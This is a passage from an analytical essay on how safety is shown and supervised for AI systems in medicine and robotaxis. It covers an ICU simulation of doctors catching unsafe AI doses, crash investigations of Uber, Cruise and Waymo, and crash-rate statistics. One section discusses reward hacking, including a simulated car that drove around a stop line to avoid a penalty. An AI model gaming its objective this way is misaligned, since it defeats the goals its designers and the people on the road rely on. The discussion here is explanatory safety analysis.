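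The second result is less advanced than it sounds because the gallbladders came from dead pigs, so the robot did not have to cope with bleeding or with movement from breathing. The robot had also learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, so its success is little evidence about reinforcement learning. In a staged programme, the next subjects would be live animals, then patients with a surgeon ready to take over. That surgeon might have only a second or two to prevent a cut in the wrong place, much less time than a doctor has to check an insulin dose.

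### Removing the safety driver

Robotaxi companies also work in stages. They first test with a safety driver who can brake or steer, then without one, and finally carry paying passengers. One California agency issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public deployment, and another decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

Releasing robotaxis in stages resembles a series of clinical trials, but pedestrians and other drivers, unlike patients in a trial, haven't agreed to take part. Medical researchers also normally fix the number of patients and the measure of success in advance, whereas a robotaxi company can have much more freedom to decide when its own results are good enough.

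Removing the safety driver is the hardest step to justify from the stage before it. A good record with a safety driver reflects the car and the driver together, just as the Shanghai results reflected both the policy and the doctors. Engineers can replay each takeover in a simulator to estimate whether the car would have crashed on its own, but the estimate depends on how accurately the simulator predicts the reactions of everyone nearby. A company can reduce the risk by starting with a few driverless cars on quiet streets in good weather, and adding faster roads and worse conditions later.

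### What intensive-care doctors caught

All these stages assume that the supervisor will notice a dangerous decision. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. The ward had a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers.

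Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the experiment went as follows:

1. The doctor examined the patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.
2. A screen showed doses recommended by an AI system, with explanations.
3. The doctor chose again, and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion.
4. The doctor said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

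The researchers had invented the recommendations. Four of the six were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The first was always safe, to establish some trust. The researchers told the doctors that the advice came from a system that had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested on new patients. They revealed the truth after the experiment.

Doctors stopped 83 percent of the 76 unsafe recommendations, so about 13 would have gone ahead. Counting requests for senior help, they stopped or questioned 92 percent. They also stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations. Junior doctors asked for help 70 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for senior doctors.

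In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

The explanations did not seem to help doctors investigate bad advice. The screen showed four kinds: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how it would change the predicted risk of death, which measurements had mattered most, and which past cases had influenced the system. The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI screen 37 percent more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more often at the explanations, the chart or the monitor. The doctors apparently recognised a dangerous dose because it was far from what they would have given, without working out why the system had recommended it. Festor and colleagues did not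 test a version without explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations affected the doctors' decisions.

Supervision on a real ward could work better than it did in the study, because a doctor can watch how a patient responds and correct a dose an hour later. It could also work worse, because the doctors in the study had no time pressure and no other patients, and the unsafe doses were extreme by design. A dose that was only somewhat too high would have been harder to spot.

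### Attention when the system is usually right

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe. A system that was wrong so often would never reach a hospital, and people may check less carefully as errors become rarer. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, and doctors stopped the same proportions of safe and unsafe recommendations as in the study, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. About 97 percent of their interventions would be mistaken. Busy doctors who noticed this would probably intervene less, and would then miss more of the unsafe doses.

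The insulin trials are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it. In the trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. Nearly all the doses may have been good, or the doctors may have stopped looking closely, and the adoption rate doesn't show which. At the Shanghai hospital, bedside specialists adopted more of the reinforcement learning policy's plans after working with it for a few weeks. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, which is desirable only if it was warranted.

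The problem is worse on the road, because a safety driver may go for hours with nothing to do and then have only a second to react. The safety driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe was distracted.

Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma that doctors can't solve by paying closer attention. If they form their own opinion about every patient, the system adds little, but if they don't, they accept its advice blindly. This seems overstated for insulin, because a doctor can recognize a dose that is far too high much faster than they could calculate the right one. It is more convincing for sepsis, where doctors given identical information in the simulation chose widely different doses.

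Supporters of supervision can reply that attention is measurable. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether their staff are paying attention. A hospital could run a similar test in a simulated ward, as Festor and colleagues did, and a robotaxi company can use a camera to monitor its safety drivers. Supervision that has passed such a test deserves some weight in a safety case, while a rule that a human must confirm every decision doesn't deserve much by itself.

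### Harms too rare for a small trial

Even perfectly attentive supervisors can't detect a harm that doesn't occur during the trial. A system that seriously harmed 17 percent of patients would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 16 patients without an incident. With the 75 patients in the larger trial's software group, a system that seriously harmed 4 percent would have about the same chance, and that rate would still be far too high for an insulin system.

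The Omnipod 5 study was much larger, following 240 people for 13 weeks, a total of 60 years of use. But if a fault injured one user in 10,000 each year, the study would have had only a 0.6 percent chance of including a case. Among 100,000 users, the same fault would injure about ten people a year. Trials also leave out many of the people most likely to be harmed. FDA warns against using the system during pregnancy, dialysis or critical illness because nobody had evaluated its safety in those groups. It also warns people who take hydroxyurea, a drug that can make the sensor read too high and the pump deliver too much insulin.

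Defenders of staged release answer that the stages can miss some rare harms before release, as long as they keep the number of people exposed small while those harms are unknown. This requires the company to expand slowly and keep collecting data. By this reasoning, the first years on the market are another stage, which is why the FDA can require studies after release.

This reply works best when a harm is easy to recognise, like a car crash that leaves wreckage and a police report. Severe low blood sugar also happens to people whose pumps work properly, so someone has to judge whether the device caused each case, as happened with the three cases in the Omnipod study. A randomised comparison avoids that judgement but needs many patients. If one patient in 1,000 would have a severe episode anyway and a device doubled the risk, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have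 an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. The largest randomised trial of automated insulin delivery in type 2 diabetes that *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes had 319 participants in total.

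## What caused the serious failures on the road

Automated cars record what their sensors detect, and investigators can ask for the data after a crash. The official record is therefore a fair test of the five views, which differ on whether the main danger is a wrong objective, a gap in what developers told the system about the world, a bad fallback, or a company that didn't look for hazards or supervise its tests. The best-documented cases come from Uber, Cruise and Waymo.

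### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber was testing an automated Volvo on a fixed route in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat. At 9:58 pm, a 49-year-old woman was walking a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go, and what the car did |
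|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane. The car planned to steer around her |
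| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Into the car's path. A one-second hold on braking began |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle | The hold ended, an alarm sounded and the car planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Bicycle | The operator took the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected the woman from more than 100 metres away. The software predicted an object's movement partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed. Although she was walking steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a new object with no history each time it relabelled her. It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane.

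The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and the right label might not have been enough, because the design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software assigned them no destination and could predict their path only from their observed speed, and only while their label stayed the same.

### The one-second hold

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back the brakes for one second to guard against false alarms, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car braked to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

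By a rough calculation from these figures, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it reached her. At that moment, the software was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. When the emergency began, about 22 metres remained. Braking at once, without the hold, would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 within the same limits. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have reduced the speed to about 23 mph, which gives a pedestrian a much better chance of survival. The hold and the slow build-up both made the crash worse, but most of the time available for braking had already passed because of the failed prediction.

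The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber resolved both problems by moving its radar to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

### What the investigators concluded

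The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

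Investigators found that Uber contributed to the crash by failing to assess risk adequately, oversee its operators effectively, or guard adequately against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. They traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. They also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross at that spot while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

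Uber had designed a car that could not handle emergencies and relied on one operator to handle them instead. That fallback failed because she was distracted, and the company had done too little to prevent this. Naming her as the probable cause makes the crash sound more like a human error than it was.

Better prediction might have prevented the crash even without the safety operator's intervention. Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that it identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The test was easy because Uber's engineers had spent months studying this crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

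Uber's earlier test record gave little warning. Since September 2016, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car. Uber's cars had struck something only twice, a bent bollard and a parked car, and the operator was steering when the car hit the parked one.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The Cruise crash began with a human driver, who hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. What followed is known mainly from Cruise's recall filing, a state order and investigators working for Cruise's lawyers:

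1. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, and came to a stop.
2. Its collision-detection software registered the impact as one from the side.
3. For that kind of collision, the programmed response was to pull out of traffic, so the car set off again.
4. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching about 7 mph, before it stopped for good.

She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the data, found that a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software did not keep track of them after the impact.

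Pulling over is normally a safety measure, since a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The robotaxi carried out this fallback as designed, when it should have stayed still. A better objective for ordinary driving would probably not have helped, because the car misclassified the collision and then responded wrongly.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November. It estimated that, without a fix, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week would cover that distance in 5 to 50 weeks, but a developer could easily finish a large test programme without seeing such a crash.

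Weak organisation contributed less directly to the dragging than to the death in Tempe, but it made the aftermath worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and said the company had not shown it the footage of the second movement. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection, but had not told officials about the dragging. Cruise also paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

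### Waymo cars at stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation after a Waymo car passed such a bus in Atlanta. Waymo's fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had very likely been other cases.

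Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles and describes how the fault arose. The software had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After this, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

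The feature had existed before without causing this behaviour. Neither it nor the new prediction method was necessarily unsafe alone, so a team that tested them separately could have passed both.

Waymo knew of 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. At 2 million miles a week, its cars received about one citation every 1.2 million miles. A test programme of 100,000 miles of ordinary driving would have had about an 8 percent chance of leading to a citation. Testing the new release on a track or in simulation, in front of a school bus with its stop arm extended, would have been far more likely to expose the fault.

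Monitoring worked fairly well at first. Waymo's checks found the earliest known case, on 22 September, without a citation. Its engineers identified the cause in October. The company then validated new software that no longer prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the bus, and installed it between 5 and 17 November.

### Violations after the fix

Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at certain times before the company filed the recall. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall.

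On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the fix, a Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the empty car drove past the extended stop arms.

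In this case, the car stopped and requested help, as a cautious designer would want. The error came from the human fallback. A rule against moving while the arm was out might not have stopped the car either, because its system could not confirm whether the signals were active. Requiring the car to wait for that confirmation would have been safer but would sometimes block traffic.

Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. The robotaxi's behaviour may not look unusual compared with the average driver's, but it plainly fell short of Britain's standard of the careful and competent driver.

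In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. In Austin, one car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations. Since Austin had counted its 19 violations before the recall, most of the incidents after the fix must be in addition to those.

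Waymo responds that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited. The regulator has not yet said what caused the later incidents.

None of the reported school-bus violations injured anyone. Separately, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating the collision. Neither has published a cause, so it is too early to count the collision as evidence for or against any of the five views.

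### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's failures on freeways followed a similar course. Another Waymo filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to prevent this. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

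The filing attributes these entries to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" not recognising the construction zone. These problems need different remedies, because better priorities would have helped only if a car had recognised the cones and crossed them anyway. Waymo changed both the priorities and the recognition, and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

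This was not enough to prevent more closed-lane incidents. Waymo's next filing lists eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In one group of cases, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* puts it in the week before 17 November, which better fits the three incidents on the 9th. At about the same time, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

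On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new entries followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, its second freeway halt of the year.

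According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo stresses that the entries near the Route 101 site involved no collisions or injuries. The company has also reported none for the closed-lane incidents as a whole. This is weak evidence that the entries were safe. If one entry in ten led to a collision, 11 entries would still pass without one about 31 percent of the time. People working on a freeway have little protection from a car that comes through the cones at speed, so the DMV had good reason not to wait for an injury.

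### Five recalls in a year

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, one for the closed lanes and the other for officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision behind the second recall, in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. The car apparently stopped following the directions once it could no longer detect the officer. Uber's software had a related weakness, since it discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement whenever it reclassified her.

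Waymo had also recalled 3,791 vehicles in May because of flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it.

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Reported harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moving off too early at stopped school buses | No collisions | New software, but further violations followed |
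| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing instead of stopping for a flooded road | No injuries listed | At first, limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | No injuries listed | New software, but further entries followed |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No collisions or injuries | No freeway driving until Waymo has a fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for an officer's hand signals | One collision | New software, installed by 6 November |

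Waymo still had no final fix for the closed lanes on 30 November. These problems don't show that its cars crash more often than human drivers overall. But the company twice installed a fix and then had further incidents of the same kind. The fixes may have reduced the rate of incidents, or removed one cause and left another. Either way, a developer's own validation of a fix is less trustworthy than its first safety case, because the engineers test the fix under time pressure and with the known failures in mind.

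### Sorting the failures by cause

For each failure, the table lists the cause best supported by public evidence and a method that could have found the problem before release, or at least prevented the harm.

| Failure | Main cause | Other causes | Method that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Gap in the software's picture of the world: people crossing away from crosswalks | Two bad fallbacks, the hold on braking and an unsupervised operator, and weak organisation | Hazard analysis of the whole system, plus independent emergency braking |
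| Cruise, San Francisco | Bad fallback: pulling over with a person under the car | Software that misread the collision | Hazard analysis of the fallback itself |
| Waymo, school buses before the fix | Wrong priorities | A change to the prediction software | School-bus tests repeated after every update, or a fixed rule to wait |
| Waymo, Austin, 12 January | Bad fallback: a wrong answer from a person | A car that couldn't tell whether the signals were active | Test questions for remote assistants |
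| Waymo, flooded road | Wrong response to a hazard it had detected | None stated | A fixed rule to stop |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise closures, or both | A first fix that was not enough | Tests with many kinds of closure, and a slower return to freeways |
| Waymo, hand signals | Probably a gap: an officer hidden for a moment | None stated | Tests in which something blocks the view |

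Any failure looks easy to predict once it has happened, so the last column overstates how well the methods would have predicted these failures. Still, several of the questions were ordinary. For example, an engineer using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, as in the drone study, would have asked when pulling over after a collision could be dangerous, and a fairly obvious answer is when a person is lying under the car.

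The cases fit the whole-system view best, because in most of them the danger arose from interactions between components, or between the car and a person who was supposed to help it. They also partly support the view that the objective must come first. Waymo's filings describe wrong priorities at school buses, and possibly at closed lanes, in cases that involved no distracted driver.

The record gives less support to simple versions of the other views. More simulated practice would not have prepared Uber's car for a pedestrian in the middle of the block if the simulated pedestrians all used crosswalks. Fixed limits would probably have helped at the flooded road, but Cruise's pull-over was also a safety mechanism, and it did the worst damage. Staged release put an operator in Uber's car but did not ensure that she watched the road. Waymo also expands in stages, with closed-course trials and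 phased testing on public roads, but its cars still drove into closed lanes. The stages did at least give the company and the DMV an obvious way to contain the problem, by taking the cars off freeways and leaving them on city streets.

### Whether any of this was reward hacking

The public record is not enough to call any of these failures reward hacking, because robotaxi companies do not publish their training objectives. The school-bus fault does resemble the failures in simulators. A car that drives past children in order to stop blocking a bus seems to be pursuing a badly weighted goal, much as the Tartu car drove around the end of a stop line to avoid a penalty. But in the Tartu case the reward function was published, so anyone could check that the manoeuvre scored well.

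Waymo's description fits at least three explanations. Training may have set too high a penalty for blocking a bus. Engineers may have written the priority by hand, in which case no learning algorithm exploited a flaw in its objective. Or the priorities may have been reasonable, but the new prediction software wrongly reported that the bus was trying to move. The filing suggests that the third was the trigger, but doesn't explain how the software came to rank clearing the way above waiting. NHTSA's recall form has a space for the cause of the defect, and it is blank in Waymo's filings on school buses, floods and construction zones.

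Reward hacking is an unproven and unlikely explanation for the Tempe crash. The NTSB describes thresholds, a timer and rules for assigning destinations, which all look like engineers' choices rather than the results of training. Cruise's pull-over was also a programmed response.

An investigator with access to the training system could determine whether a faulty reward caused the cars to pass stopped school buses. For a recorded encounter, the investigator would compare the reward for waiting until the bus's stop arm folds in with the reward for driving past. If driving past scores higher, the reward was wrong and the car had learned to exploit it. If waiting scores higher, the reward was correct in that situation, and the fault lay in the car's perception, predictions or training.

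## How much driving it takes to show that a car is safe

According to Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, wants driverless cars judged by consistent data over millions of miles, not by one viral video or isolated incident. Critics of this approach say that such data arrives only after the public has taken the risk, and that a good average can hide a fault that rarely causes a crash. The number of miles needed depends mainly on how rare the harm is and how large an improvement the developer wants to prove.

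### Where 275 million miles comes from

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far test cars would have to drive. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. A car then has a chance of (1 − F)ⁿ of driving n miles without a death. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than F, a developer needs a deathless run so long that a car with rate F would complete it only 5 percent of the time:

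(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F).

If a car has a probability F of a fatal crash in each mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, this chance must be at most 5%, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F). When F is tiny, this is about 3 / F. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so test cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are safer than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

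The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. With one death the developer needs about 435 million miles, and with two about 580 million. A car safer than human drivers can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

Passing would show only that the car is no worse than people. A modest improvement takes far more driving to prove, because the developer has to tell two similar rates apart. Suppose the car's death rate is 20 percent lower. Over 275 million miles, one would expect 3 deaths with human drivers and 2.4 with the car, and no test could separate those. Over 11.3 billion miles, one would expect 124 and 99. Counts like these vary by chance by about the square root of the expected number, here 10, so a gap of 25 stands out. For an improvement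 A over a human rate H, the formula is

n = (1 − A) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (A² × H),

where 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence and 0.842 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Because A is squared, small improvements are very expensive to prove. An improvement of 5 percent would take 215 billion miles.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
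| Show the car is no worse than people, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Show it is 20 percent better than people | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove a car's safety by test-driving it before release. Waymo's cars have since driven almost 275 million miles without a driver, but mostly as taxis, so this record could not have justified starting the taxi service.

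### How Waymo's human benchmark works

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places, or about 841 fewer. It counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. To get the human figure, the company does the following:

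1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
4. It raises the number of injury crashes, because people don't report about 32 percent of them to the police.

The second step is needed because when two human drivers collide, both cars contribute miles to the human total, but when a robotaxi hits a human driver, only one car belongs to the robotaxi fleet. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the 1.9 figure would make it look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

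The fourth step favours Waymo but accounts for only part of its advantage. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower than the human rate instead of 82 percent lower.

Waymo compares its crash rate with the average driver's, but nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers. If the average driver had 1.9 times as many injury crashes as a careful one, as in the earlier illustration, Waymo's rate would still be about 66 percent below the careful driver's.

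Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. The 82 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how safe its cars were on the freeways California barred them from.

### What insurers' researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, accounted for unreported crashes by removing robotaxi incidents that an ordinary driver would not have reported, rather than by adding unreported human crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent of them. Of that 22 percent, 64 incidents involved Waymo cars without a driver.

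| Analysis | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271 million | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo | 271 million | Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo | 271 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crash worth reporting | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
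| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

The 68 percent figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Two quite different methods thus both show a large reduction, but they are not fully independent, because both use the crash reports that Waymo sends to NHTSA and the mileage that Waymo publishes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that no other company publishes its driverless mileage, so the institute could not calculate crash rates for other companies.

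The size of the benefit in a single city is much less certain. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers around San Francisco had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. The rest is probably mostly because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars drive, while IIHS used the whole urban area. Waymo's injury crash rate there is 90 percent lower than the human rate by its own method and 76 percent lower by the institute's. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but that was based on two crashes.

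Some of the reduction in injuries also comes from empty cars. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, and 81 percent of the crashes with an empty car damaged only property, compared with 55 percent of those with an occupied car. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes, which is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction.

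Insurance claims are another check, since they don't depend on police reports. According to Waymo, a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with the company covered 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared only with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so Waymo's newer vehicles don't explain most of the difference. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently.

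### What the record can establish about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It groups deaths with serious injuries. Its cars have had about 3 crashes in this combined category, where human drivers would have had about 58. This is strong evidence that its cars cause severe harm less often overall than human drivers do.

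The threshold of 275 million miles doesn't fit Waymo well, because it is based on data from all American roads. On surface streets in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, the threshold would be 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Human drivers would have about six such crashes in 271 million miles.

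If Waymo had no fatal crashes, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 1 in 400 chance of doing that well. If all three of Waymo's worst crashes were fatal, the chance would be 15 percent. The statistical case on deaths therefore depends on whether two or three crashes were fatal. IIHS found no fatal Waymo crashes up to the end of 2024, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same 50 million miles.

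### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis drive about a seventh as many miles a week as Waymo's (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*), and Tesla has published much less about them. The company began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with employees on board to supervise. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA, two with minor injuries (CBS News, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*). *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites an estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate.

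That comparison is unreliable because companies report bumps that ordinary drivers don't. Fourteen crashes in about 800,000 miles is 17.5 per million miles. If only 22 percent were worth reporting, as in the IIHS sample, the rate would be 3.8, slightly below the human rate of 4.06. The true figure is probably in between, because NHTSA had stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents shortly before Tesla's launch. An outside researcher could settle this by reading the crash descriptions, but Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla withholds them as confidential.

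*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Tesla's head of AI software cited 380,000 miles driven without supervision and with "zero notable incidents". By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, and would have none about a quarter of the time.

The company's first robotaxi safety report, in October, is better evidence. It covers 4.99 million km (3.1 million miles) without an injury or an airbag deployment, a distance over which Tesla would expect human drivers to have nine injury crashes and four airbag crashes, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). If Tesla's benchmark is fair and it has counted every injury, cars no safer than human drivers would drive that far without an injury crash about once in 8,000 times. The record is almost no evidence about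 serious injuries, because at Waymo's benchmark rate human drivers would have had fewer than one serious-injury crash in 3.1 million miles.

The total has since grown, and Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether this included supervised driving, so the figure can't be used to calculate a crash rate. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the critical newsletter Motorhead (2026), finds that robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's latest data are rising faster than miles driven.

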